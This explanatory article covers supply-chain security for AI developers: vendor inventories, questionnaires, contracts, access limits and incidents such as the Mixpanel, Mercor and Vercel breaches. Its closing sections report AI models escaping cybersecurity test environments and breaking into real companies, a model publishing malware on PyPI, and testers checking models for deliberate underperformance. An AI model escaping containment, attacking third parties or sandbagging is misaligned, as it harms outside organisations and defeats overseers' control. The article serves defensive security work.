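# Supply-chain security for AI developers: vendor review, software updates and compliance monitoring

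## What AI developers depend on and what attackers want from it

Supply-chain security is the part of computer security that deals with harm that comes through other people's products and services. A company can guard its own computers well and still lose data because an intruder broke into the firm that answers its support calls, or added a few malicious lines to free software that its engineers install every day. In the best-known case, which came to light in December 2020, hackers working for Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network-monitoring product from the American company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the updates.

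AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic depend on outsiders at nearly every step. They rent computers, pay other firms for training data, hire outside staff and build on free software written by strangers. A vendor is an outside company or contractor that supplies a service, data, software or staff. A dependency is software, a model or a dataset that someone else made and that the developer needs to build or run its own system.

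### Who supplies an AI developer

OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* of 2 June 2026 names 19 outside firms that process the data of OpenAI's business customers. Six of them supply cloud infrastructure, meaning rented computers in a data centre: Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, Amazon and the chipmaker Cerebras. Most of the rest sell business software. Snowflake stores data for analysis, Okta runs user sign-in, and Salesforce and Intercom help with customer support. TaskUs supplies contract labour in the Philippines for customer support and for reviewing content that OpenAI's models have flagged. For a bank that buys ChatGPT Enterprise, these OpenAI vendors are subprocessors, which are a vendor's own vendors that handle the customer's data.

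The list is limited to customer data, so it leaves out suppliers that work on the models themselves. Mercor, for example, recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). Outside testers also probe models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards; VentureBeat names the British government's AI Security Institute and the company Gray Swan.

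Many dependencies have no vendor. Axios, a free JavaScript package that programs use to send requests over the web, is one of thousands. Developers also depend on public models and datasets. Hugging Face, a public website, hosts models that anyone may upload or download, and the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion trained it on LAION-5B, a free collection of five billion image-text pairs. A developer can send a vendor such as Snowflake a questionnaire, write security terms into the contract and leave if the answers are unsatisfactory, but the volunteers who maintain a free package have no obligation to it.

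These kinds overlap. As Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, the chipmaker Nvidia also publishes ready-made software environments for its hardware, and a patch to one of them changes every training job and live service that builds on it.

### From source code to a user's laptop

Suppose an engineer writes a small desktop program that takes a typed question, sends it to a model and shows the answer. She writes the program as source code, which is plain text that people can read. To send requests over the web, she uses a package, which is a bundle of ready-made code with a name and a version number. She adds the package's name to a file, and a tool on her laptop downloads the package from a package registry, a public store such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python.

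The package depends on other packages, so the tool fetches those too, along with everything they depend on. The engineer never chose these transitive dependencies and may never see their names. All of this code runs with her access rights, so if she can open the company's source code from her laptop, a malicious package three levels down can too.

When the program works, she uploads it to a shared code repository. An automated system called a build pipeline then fetches the packages again, runs the tests, assembles the finished application, signs it and publishes it. To do this, the pipeline needs credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that give a person or program access to a system). Cesarano and Monperrus note that a single pipeline may publish packages, export models and deploy live services, in which case it holds the credentials for all three.

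To sign a finished file, the pipeline computes a short fingerprint of the file and creates a signature from it with a secret key that only the company should hold. A code-signing certificate ties the matching public key to the company's name. The user's laptop computes the fingerprint again and checks it against the signature, and the check fails if even one byte has changed since signing. For Mac software, Apple adds a step called notarization, in which the developer submits the application for an automated scan before release. None of this helps if malicious code was already in the file when the pipeline signed it, or if an attacker has stolen the key.

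On 31 March 2026, the automated job that signs OpenAI's Mac applications downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026). The job had access to the signing certificate for the ChatGPT desktop application and three other products. An attacker with that certificate could have passed off malware as OpenAI's software. OpenAI concluded from the order of steps in the job that the malicious code had probably not captured the certificate. It replaced the certificate anyway and told Mac users to update by 8 May.

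### What a break-in can expose

Different suppliers sit close to different assets.

| Supplier | What a break-in exposes most directly | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and hardware | Model weights, training data, user data | Models and stored data sit on these machines |
| Business software | User data | Analytics and support tools hold customer records |
| Data and labelling firms | Training data and methods | They learn what data the developer wants |
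| Contractors | Unreleased models, user data | They hold working accounts in the developer's systems |
| Outside testers | Unreleased models | They may work on a model before its release |
| Open-source packages | Source code, signing certificates, cloud accounts | The code runs on engineers' laptops and in build pipelines |
| Models and datasets made by others | The behaviour of the developer's own model, and any computer that loads a malicious file | The developer trains on them or runs them |

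Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters or usage limits. *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the security company Irregular, identifies 38 distinct routes of attack. It summarises a report that Irregular's chief executive wrote with the research organisation RAND. Weights are files, though, so a developer can keep them on a few closely guarded servers.

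Training methods are harder to contain, because they exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. They are also very valuable. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), estimates that better methods caused the computing power a language model needs to reach a given level of performance to halve about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The report lists four supply-chain routes to this knowledge: the services and equipment a developer uses, vendors with access to information, front operations and ruses, and code that goes into the developer's own software.

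Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated the software routes as feasible even for the weakest class of attacker, roughly one person with limited expertise, a few days and $1,000. Tampering with hardware looked much harder because it requires physical access or a foothold in manufacturing. These ratings are based on judgement rather than counts of real attacks. The same experts worried most about people, including employees who accidentally reveal information in conversation, so even perfect control of suppliers would not address their largest concern.

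Anything that runs on an engineer's machine can reach source code and signing certificates. In May 2026 malicious code in TanStack, another free JavaScript library, reached two OpenAI employees' devices and then a limited set of source code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). The attackers took some credentials. The repositories also held signing certificates, and OpenAI replaced those for all its applications. It found no evidence that the attackers had reached user data or compromised its intellectual property. Source code can also leak with no supplier involved. In March 2026 Anthropic published 513,000 lines of its coding tool Claude Code through a packaging mistake, VentureBeat reported.

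User data tends to leak through business software. In November 2025, an intruder in the systems of Mixpanel, which tracked how visitors used OpenAI's developer website, exported users' names, email addresses and rough locations. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) says that no chats or passwords were taken, but warns that the stolen details could make fraudulent emails more convincing.

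Attackers may also want access to an unreleased model, a target more specific to AI. In April 2026, a handful of people in a private online chat reportedly got into Mythos, a model that Anthropic had opened only to about 40 companies. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account that one member was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one, and that the group guessed the model's location partly from information other hackers had taken from Mercor. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment.

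Cloud accounts themselves have resale value because running large models costs money. Within about four and a half hours of a malicious release of LiteLLM, a free library that connects programs to AI services, in October 2026, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models each account could use. Criminals who do this run AI services at the victim's expense, which security researchers call "LLMjacking", according to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*.

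### Why trust passes along the chain

Installing a package means running code from whoever can publish it. That group includes the maintainers, anyone who has stolen a maintainer's credentials, and anyone who controls a tool that the maintainers use. In an earlier attack on LiteLLM, in March 2026, the attackers stole credentials through Trivy, a free tool that searches software for security holes, and used them to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM. Mercor was among the victims, and it held material from the AI developers, according to VentureBeat. One of those developers could have vetted Mercor thoroughly without hearing of Trivy.

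Commercial vendors form chains too. OpenAI lists Google's cloud service as a vendor, and Google Cloud lists the Indian company Infosys for technical support and Innodata for data labelling. These public lists show that a path from Infosys to OpenAI's data may exist, but not whether any Infosys engineer has access to that data. Some chains are circular. OpenAI lists Cloudflare, which delivers its web content, and Cloudflare lists OpenAI and Anthropic as subprocessors for one of its products.

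A longer supply chain is riskier because small risks add up. Suppose a developer has 100 suppliers, and each independently has a 1% chance per year of a break-in that reaches its customers. The chance of at least one such break-in in a given year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. In practice, many suppliers use the same packages, so their risks are not independent, and a single bad release can affect dozens of them within hours.

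### The layers of an AI system

Cesarano and Monperrus, of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology, sort this software into four layers. Data acquisition covers the programs that collect, clean and label datasets. Model training covers those that turn datasets into a model. Integration and inference covers everything that turns the model into a product, including its standing instructions, document search, links to other tools and filters on its answers. The fourth layer is a shared substrate of build pipelines, monitoring tools, operating systems and chip drivers that the other three rely on. An intruder in the substrate can affect data, training and the live product at once. The layers also feed back into one another, since developers reuse records from live products as training data.

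To gauge the scale, Cesarano and Monperrus assembled an illustrative system from 48 open-source projects. Those projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which resolve to 11,508 packages when transitive dependencies are included. The system contains about 392 million lines of code, with 82.6 million in the chosen projects and nearly four times as many, 309 million, in their dependencies. No company is known to run this exact set, which the researchers selected so that every function had at least one project with documented commercial use. The count omits chip drivers and the transitive dependencies of projects in C and C++.

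The paper argues more broadly that ordinary software security leaves four gaps when applied to a trained model. Engineers can read source code or rebuild a program from it, but nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its weights.

The first gap is in verification. With ordinary software, an independent party can sometimes rebuild a program from the same source and get an identical file, so any difference suggests tampering. Training isn't repeatable in this way because computers round off numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of additions, which varies from run to run. Over millions of steps, even two runs without tampering end with different weights. An intruder in the training cluster could therefore plant a hidden behaviour, and the finished model would still carry valid signatures. Cesarano and Monperrus propose checking the repeatable steps, such as data preparation,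 by rerunning them and comparing the results, so that only the training run has to be taken on trust.

AI developers also have trouble returning to an earlier version of a system. Software teams keep a lockfile, a record of the exact version of every package, so they can go back to a set that worked. No such file links a model to the instructions, search index and add-on weights that work only with that model. When the model belongs to another company, that company decides when to retire each version. Some providers do offer dated versions, so Cesarano and Monperrus overstate the problem when they argue that the customer cannot roll back such a model at all.

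Faults are also harder to see. A mismatched package usually crashes, but a model with the wrong search index keeps returning fluent answers that are slightly worse, and the usual dashboards of speed and error rates show no problem. It is harder still to trace a fault to its source, or to find everything built from a bad source. In December 2023 researchers at Stanford identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B and recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible, but nobody could produce a full list of those models.

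For *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) gathered 312,868 security discussions among developers on Hugging Face and GitHub and studied 753 closely. They found that problems with models and data often had no concrete fix. Attackers, however, have seldom needed to exploit such problems. In the paper's main example, someone used a flaw to publish malicious versions of Ultralytics, a popular AI package, containing a hidden cryptocurrency miner. Developers began to suspect it when the copy on PyPI did not match what they expected.

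## How a vendor is reviewed, contracted and limited

In vendor review, a company decides whether an outside firm may hold its data or enter its systems, and on what terms. The company usually lists and ranks its vendors first, then uses a questionnaire, a contract and technical limits on access, and repeats the review until each vendor leaves. OpenAI publishes the terms it asks suppliers to accept, so outsiders can see its requirements in some detail, but they have a much harder time seeing how strictly OpenAI enforces them.

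### Inventory and ranking

A vendor inventory lists each vendor, the data it receives, the systems it can access and the employee responsible for it. Companies often build the inventory from payment records, so they miss free tools. Entries become outdated when an engineer sends a vendor another data field or adds its script to another web page.

OpenAI's *Professional Services Security Measures* requires subcontractors who work on its customers' projects to submit a plan at least 15 days before they hold customer data on their own systems. The plan sets out the types of data, where the subcontractor will store them, how long it will keep them and how it will delete them.

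The developer then ranks its vendors so it can focus most of its effort on a few. It should score each vendor on the data the vendor holds and on what an intruder could do with the vendor's access. It makes sense to rank by the higher score, not the average, because a vendor that stores almost nothing may still be able to change the developer's code. Here is how that might work for three vendors of an imaginary AI developer.

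| | Analytics script | Labelling firm | Cloud host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data held | Account details, pages visited | Prompts, answers, grading instructions | Weights, training data, user chats |
| Access | Runs code in visitors' browsers | Accounts on an unreleased model | Control of the physical machines |
| Rank | Low for data, sometimes high for access | High | Highest |
| Main questions | Which fields does it collect? Who can change the script? | Who are the workers, and whose laptops do they use? | Which staff can enter the machines? Who holds the encryption keys? |
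| Evidence | Short questionnaire and a look at the data actually sent | Full questionnaire, audit report, check of worker accounts | Audit reports, test summaries, review of the system's design |
| Most useful limit | No names or emails, no script on account pages | Named accounts that expire, no bulk downloads | Keys held by the developer, alerts when anyone copies weights |

The analytics script is the easiest of the three to misjudge. If a web page loads the script from the vendor's server, anyone who controls that server can change what the script does, and a script can usually read whatever the page displays. On a page where customers create API keys (the passwords that let their programs use a model), the script could read the keys. The same vendor might therefore rank as low risk on a marketing page and high risk on an account page.

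The cloud host's ranking is obvious but hard to act on. The largest hosts give all customers much the same reports and seldom let a customer inspect a data centre, and a developer renting thousands of chips can't switch hosts in a week.

### Questionnaires and evidence

The vendor next fills in a questionnaire, which is longer for higher-ranked vendors. Many companies use a standard form so that a vendor can reuse its answers. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, publishes one for cloud services called the CAIQ, and the membership organisation Shared Assessments offers a broader one called the SIG. The CAIQ includes questions about, for example, whether independent auditors assess the vendor at least once a year and whether it keeps an inventory of all its supply-chain relationships.

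VentureBeat argues that such forms leave out the systems that attackers used in the spring of 2026. It recommends adding a question that begins "Does your organization red-team its release pipeline". Red-teaming here means deliberately attacking the system that publishes the vendor's software to find its weaknesses. The question is better than most because the vendor must also give the date and scope of the last such test, and so can't answer by just ticking a box.

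VentureBeat also proposes that vendors require every maintainer of a package to sign in with a hardware security key, because the attackers reached Mercor through stolen credentials for the free package LiteLLM. This proposal is less practical, since Mercor could hardly have imposed that rule on the maintainers of every package it used. A more useful question for a customer to ask would have been how soon Mercor installs new releases, because Mercor controls that timing.

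Questionnaires are cheap, and they can reveal that a vendor has no security staff or lets employees sign in with only a password. The customer can also cite the written answers in a dispute. However, vendors write these answers themselves and tend to describe policy rather than practice. By May 2026, for example, OpenAI was already rolling out settings that would have blocked the malicious TanStack download, but the two affected laptops had not yet received them. OpenAI could have described its policy truthfully without a customer learning that those laptops were unprotected.

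OpenAI seems to share these doubts. Its *Vendor Security Program Manager* (2026), a job advertisement from January, describes assessments that examine vendors' configurations, controls and logs, "moving beyond questionnaires and attestations". OpenAI's *Third Party Risk Manager, APAC* advertises a similar post covering electronics manufacturers in Asia. The advertisements only state what OpenAI aims to do, and VentureBeat argues from four incidents. Neither the advertisements nor VentureBeat compares break-in rates between vendors that gave good answers and those that gave bad ones, which would settle how much questionnaires are worth.

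For higher-ranked vendors, the developer also asks for documents. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) requires a yearly independent audit, such as a SOC 2 audit, in which an accountant assesses a company's controls. Suppliers of online services must also hire outside testers every year to try to break into the service, the supplier's internet-facing systems and its internal network. OpenAI receives summaries of the findings. The supplier must either fix serious weaknesses that affect OpenAI's data within 60 days or promptly explain what risk remains and how it is containing that risk.

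The review ends in a decision to approve the vendor, refuse it or approve it with conditions. Commercial pressure affects this decision because the team that wants the vendor has often already chosen it. The January advertisement makes the programme manager responsible for documenting "risk acceptance" when a vendor cannot meet the requirements in full. A written acceptance records which executive made the choice, though it doesn't make the vendor safer.

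### What the contract can do

The contract turns the answers into obligations. OpenAI's security measures and the supplier data agreement that OpenAI (2023) published two years earlier cover similar ground:

| Term | What OpenAI requires | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a breach | Within 48 hours of the supplier becoming aware | The supplier may take weeks to notice |
| Audit right | Review of records and facilities, with reasonable notice | The data agreement allows an audit only where the law or a regulator requires one, or where OpenAI suspects a breach of contract |
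| New subprocessors | 30 days' notice, and OpenAI may object for any reason | A supplier may add one without telling anybody |
| Deletion | Deletion or return of data at the end, with a certificate | The supplier writes the certificate itself |

The two documents are not fully consistent. The data agreement requires the supplier to make deleted data unrecoverable on all media, whereas the security measures allow the supplier to keep backups until it deletes them on its normal schedule. The data agreement prevails in a conflict, so a supplier might also argue that the narrower audit right in that agreement applies.

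The contract also limits compensation. If an incident results from a supplier's failure to follow the measures, the supplier must repay OpenAI for costs such as legally required notices and credit monitoring, but only up to the contract's liability cap. A small labelling firm may not have the money, and compensation can't restore the secrecy of a leaked training method.

### Limits on access

Technical limits work even when a vendor breaks its promises. The developer can give the vendor an access key that expires, works only from the vendor's network, and opens one folder rather than the whole storage account. The developer can also remove sensitive data from what it sends.

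The breach at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other businesses, shows what happens when these limits are loose. In *Fireworks AI Breach*, David (2026) pieced together the dates from company notices. On 6 October 2026, Fireworks discovered that an intruder was misusing its internal credentials. The next day, someone used an Uber vendor's credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for that vendor. Uber's account of the incident links the vendor to Fireworks. Uber's alerts did not fire. The vendor told Uber on 9 October, and Uber cut the connections. Notice within 48 hours would probably not have helped, since the intruder was reading the data within about a day of Fireworks' discovery.

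Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had issued Fireworks a key to a store of records from its coding agents, and those records contained credentials. According to Cursor, the credentials led to a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension, which Cursor's marketplace served to users for about 11 hours on 29 October. Had Cursor removed the credentials, the stolen key would still have exposed customers' coding sessions, but it would not have given the attacker a way to reach users' computers.

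Restricting the key to Fireworks's network might also have helped, but only against an intruder working from outside that network. In a second intrusion on 24 October, the attacker got into Fireworks's development machines through one of its cloud hosts, and the restriction might not have stopped someone working from there. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* that the exposed data included some conversations with the AI assistant of Notion, a note-taking service. David cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all the customers' incidents.

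### Repeat review and removal

Vendors change after approval. OpenAI's suppliers must check every quarter that their staff still need the access they have, and must give OpenAI advance notice of material changes to their systems. A yearly review can miss a great deal, so some companies also pay for automated monitoring of their vendors.

A customer should review a vendor again as soon as it learns of a break-in there. In November 2026, WorkOS, which manages identities for some of OpenAI's business customers, disclosed a hack (Arghire, 2026, *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*). A WorkOS customer would want to know straight away which of its credentials WorkOS held, whether or not the intruder had touched them.

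When a vendor leaves, the developer has to revoke its keys and accounts, take its code off web pages and obtain the deletion certificate. OpenAI gives its suppliers one business day to revoke the credentials of a worker who leaves or changes jobs. Removing a whole vendor is harder, because different teams may have issued it keys over several years. The developer can also use the inventory to find these keys, and David recommends practising the cut-off before an emergency.

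### The Mixpanel incident

In *Our response to a recent security incident*, OpenAI's web analytics vendor Mixpanel dates the start of the break-in to 8 November 2025, when it detected a campaign of fraudulent text messages. OpenAI says Mixpanel became aware on 9 November that an attacker had entered part of its systems and exported a dataset. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, and on 25 November it shared the affected data. OpenAI published its notice the next day.

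By then OpenAI had removed Mixpanel from its live services. It also stopped using the company, began wider security reviews of its other vendors and raised its requirements for all of them. Jungco (2025) noted in *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach* that OpenAI did not say how many people the incident affected.

On 19 December OpenAI corrected the notice, which had mentioned only users of its API (the service through which other companies' programs use its models). The export also covered a limited number of ChatGPT users who had submitted help-centre tickets or been logged in to the developer website. OpenAI says it had notified all of them in its original outreach. A good inventory would have listed the help centre as a source of Mixpanel's data and made the mistake less likely.

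A review questionnaire might have revealed whether Mixpanel's staff used hardware security keys, which defeat most fake sign-in pages. The 48-hour contract deadline applies only to the first warning, and OpenAI's standard data agreement sets no separate deadline for identifying the people affected. Mixpanel could have met the deadline and still taken 16 days to hand over the dataset. OpenAI has not said when the first warning came, or whether Mixpanel had signed these terms.

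Data minimisation, which means sending a vendor only what it needs for the job, would have helped most. OpenAI says that it used Mixpanel to understand product usage and improve its services. Measured against that purpose, the exposed fields look like this:

| Exposed field | Needed to study usage? | Safer substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Name | No | None needed |
| Email address | No | None needed |
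| City, state and country | Only roughly | Country |
| Operating system and browser | Yes, to find faults | Main version number |
| Referring website | Partly | Site name without the full address |
| Organisation and user IDs | Yes, to tell users apart | A random code that only OpenAI can match to an account |

Without the first two fields, the attacker would have had no names or email addresses to use in fraudulent messages. The break-in would still have happened, but most of the harm that OpenAI warned about depended on those fields. Leaving them out would cause some inconvenience, because an employee who wanted to look up a particular customer's visits would first have to match the code to an account in OpenAI's own systems.

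### What customers can see

A bank that checked OpenAI's subprocessor list before the incident would not have found Mixpanel. The list that took effect on 30 April named 12 firms (OpenAI, 2025). It covered only business customers' data, which OpenAI apparently did not think included its website analytics. By July 2026, the list had gained seven firms, five of which supply cloud infrastructure (OpenAI, 2026).

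European privacy law is one reason such lists exist. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policies, a company that processes personal data for a customer needs the customer's authorisation before it brings in a subprocessor, and must tell the customer about changes. Customers can ask OpenAI to notify them of additions, but those who don't check may accept a new subprocessor without noticing.

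OpenAI may reject a supplier's proposed subprocessor for any reason and, if they find no solution, end the contract with a partial refund. OpenAI's own customers have less power. ConductAtlas finds no guarantee that objecting to one of OpenAI's subprocessors will lead to a result that satisfies them. The French developer Mistral gives its customers ten days to object in writing, but a bank would struggle to assess an unfamiliar cloud company in that time.

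### Connected applications

Some vendors gain access to company data without a purchase and without procurement knowing about them. An employee finds a vendor's tool online, connects it to her work account and approves a list of permissions. The account provider, such as Google or Microsoft, then issues the tool a token, a string of characters that lets it read her mail or files without her password. This process uses a standard called OAuth, and each approval is called an OAuth grant.

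Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) explains why these grants are dangerous. The token keeps working after the employee changes her password, often covers mail, files and calendars together, and is seldom reviewed again. OpenAI promises business customers in its security terms that its staff reach outside services through a central sign-in system protected by a second factor. That is sensible protection for the login, but a thief with a valid token doesn't need to log in.

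Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, learned this in 2026 through a small AI company called Context.ai. In June 2025, Context.ai had released an office tool for consumers, with AI agents that could act in a user's other applications. According to Trend Micro, malware infected a Context.ai employee's computer in about February 2026 and stole credentials. The attacker used the credentials to enter Context.ai's cloud account in March and take users' OAuth tokens.

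One token belonged to a Vercel employee. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) says that Vercel was not a customer, but at least one employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's settings apparently permitted this. Context.ai noticed the intrusion in March, hired investigators and shut down the product, but did not realise until April that the attacker had probably taken tokens.

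Vercel (2026) reported that the attacker went from the employee's Google account to the employee's Vercel account, and then into Vercel's internal systems. There the attacker could read settings that customers had stored for their applications, which can include database passwords and keys for AI services. Customers could mark a stored value as "sensitive" to keep it from being read back, but they had to do this for each value. Vercel initially found that a limited subset of customers was affected, later added a small number of accounts, and closed the incident on 16 October.

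Customers may have had an earlier warning. One reported that OpenAI told them on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's announcement, that a key had leaked. The customer said the key had never existed outside Vercel. Trend Micro treats this as a single unconfirmed report, but still recommends that security teams take leaked-key warnings from AI companies seriously.

Vercel never considered buying anything from Context.ai, so no vendor questionnaire would have caught it. Trend Micro recommends treating every connected application as a vendor, with a review, regular renewal and monitoring. A company can set its Google or Microsoft accounts to refuse applications that an administrator hasn't approved. Approval has to be quick, or employees will copy their documents into personal accounts.

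The problem predates the current rush of AI tools. After the August 2025 break-in at the sales tool Salesloft Drift, the software company Elastic found that a connection to Drift had exposed one of its email accounts, although Elastic had received no notice that it was affected.

Employees at a developer's vendors also try new tools. OpenAI's supplier code of October 2026 requires suppliers to disclose any AI tool that handles OpenAI's data and get approval for it, and to report unauthorised subprocessors within 48 hours (OpenAI, 2026). A supplier can comply only if it knows which tools its staff have connected.

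## Vendors with inside access: data suppliers, contractors and model testers

OpenAI could have used Mixpanel without sending it any email addresses, but some vendors can't do their work without sensitive information or access. A firm that writes training data has to know what a good answer looks like, and the instructions it receives show what the developer is trying to teach the next model. A contractor who rates an unreleased model's answers needs an account on that model.

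Outside testers often need more access than paying customers get. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving them early versions of models, some without the usual safeguards. Tests on the finished product would show how well the safeguards block dangerous requests, but not what the model could do for someone who got around them. Some testers also read the model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it answers, to check whether it was underperforming on purpose.

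### What happened at Mercor

The data supplier Mercor has worked for Google as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Much of the data Mercor's experts write is used in the later stages of training, when a developer shapes a model with chosen examples and with rewards for good answers. Mercor could therefore learn how each client selected its data and wanted workers to label it.

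Mercor confirmed a breach linked to a malicious release of LiteLLM and said that outside investigators were examining it. The company did not answer Nolan's questions about Lapsus$, an extortion gang that claimed to have the stolen data. Lapsus$ said the data totaled up to four terabytes. The samples it posted appeared to include Slack messages, internal tickets and two videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems.

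The Next Web, citing court filings and the hackers' statements, breaks the data down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. It presents the four-terabyte total as Mercor's finding, but Nolan attributes it to the gang, so it is safer to treat the total as a claim. A lawsuit filed on 1 April alleges that the breach exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft.

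If the breakdown is right, most of the stolen data concerns the people Mercor interviewed. The breakdown does not separately list the clients' instructions, which a rival developer would want most. They could be in the Slack messages or the source code, and The Next Web cites a Wired report that training methods may have leaked. None of the developers had publicly confirmed such a leak by 4 April.

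Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely and said nothing in public. OpenAI said it was investigating but kept its projects going, and Anthropic did not comment. A pause keeps new instructions away from an intruder who may still be inside the vendor's systems, but it can't recover anything already stolen. It also interrupts the supply of data, which may be why OpenAI carried on, though neither Meta nor OpenAI has explained its decision.

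### One supplier, several rivals

Mercor worked for several competitors at once, so a single break-in could expose all of them. Secrets can also pass between clients without a break-in. An expert who grades chemistry answers for one developer and later for another will remember the first developer's instructions, even if her contract requires her to keep them confidential.

Model testing is similarly concentrated. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. An intruder at METR during those weeks might have reached the best unreleased systems of all four companies.

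Developers have reasons to accept shared suppliers. Few organisations can do the work, and an evaluator that sees four companies' models can compare them. A large supplier can also afford better security than a small one. But a developer that ranks vendors only by the harm a breach would do to itself will underestimate how attractive a shared supplier is, because thieves who would not break into a labelling firm for one client's instructions might do it for four clients'.

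### How outsiders reached Mythos

Some information taken from Mercor may have been useful within weeks. Anthropic had given about 40 companies access to its model Mythos to help them strengthen their security. On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's summary of the report, the group had used the model ever since, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access.

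Anthropic had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

Accounts of how the group gained access differ. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* says that the group guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses, with some help from a contractor's employee. Tom's Hardware says that this employee got in first and then gave colleagues access to the model. Rankiteo's blog post *Anthropic and Microsoft*, the weakest of these sources, mentions shared contractor accounts and API keys.

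Anthropic has not published whether the contractor's worker had permission to use Mythos, so it is unclear how much individual accounts would have helped. If the worker had no permission, a server that checked the account's permissions on each request would have refused the group access, even if the group had guessed the right address.

If the worker did have permission, a named account would not have stopped the first visit, but it would have shown Anthropic whose account the group was using. Several people using one account also tend to leave signs, such as logins from two cities within an hour. Anthropic could then have closed that account without cutting off the contractor's other staff, whereas closing a shared account would have locked out everyone who used it.

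This matters more when many people have access. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the 40 companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. Anthropic could not have vetted thousands of people itself, but it could have required each of them to use an account that expired.

### Tests that reached the internet

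Outsiders gained access in the Mercor and Mythos cases, but AI models have also broken into other companies' systems during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a model in a cybersecurity test had left its test environment and broken into computers at Hugging Face, the site that hosts public models. Anthropic then searched its own testing records and found that its models had broken into three real companies earlier in the year without Anthropic or the companies noticing, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company*.

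Meta disclosed a similar incident with its model Muse Spark 1.1. In August, CNBC reported that the incidents at all three developers involved the testing firm Irregular, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (2026).

In these tests, a model is asked to attack practice targets, so the practice network should have no connection to the outside world, but in each case it had one. Meta attributed this to a configuration error by the testing firm. Anthropic said that Irregular had given its models internet access because of a "misunderstanding", which does not specify which company misunderstood.

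OpenAI's case looks different because The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a previously unknown flaw in the company's own test environment, which is much harder to prevent than a wrong setting. The shared vendor therefore does not prove that the cases had the same cause. Irregular told the newspaper that it appreciated Anthropic's transparency, and both companies said they were still investigating.

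Irregular specializes in AI security, and its chief executive co-wrote RAND's report on 38 ways to steal model weights, so it would probably have done well on any vendor questionnaire. A simple technical check would have been more useful. Before each test, the developer can run a small program it has written itself inside the environment to try to reach an outside address, and start the test only if the attempt fails. The developer then doesn't have to rely on a shared understanding of what the vendor has set up. The check would probably have caught an open connection at Anthropic or Meta, but not a hidden flaw like the one at OpenAI.

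Anthropic's three cases also show that keeping records is not enough if nobody checks them. The evidence was in its files for months, but nobody looked until OpenAI's announcement prompted them to. An automatic alert on any connection from a test machine to a real company's address would not have depended on someone deciding to look.

Models that escape containment can also damage other people's supply chains. Gooding (2026) reports in *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude's PyPI Attack* that Anthropic analysed an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published malware on PyPI and compromised a security vendor.

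### How much evaluators should see

Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that more outsiders should work with unreleased models, though a security team might conclude the opposite from all this. Outside testers have usually seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release. According to Apollo, the problem behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so no test of a final version could have caught it.

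Apollo adds that much of the risk depends on the procedures around a model, including whether the company's monitoring covers every place where staff use it. A tester who receives only the model can't examine those procedures. Apollo has an interest here because it does this kind of work, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised independent evaluators deeper access in September 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see that material and publish their conclusions instead. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors who would work inside the company. Transluce and Goodfire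 study how models behave and what happens inside them.

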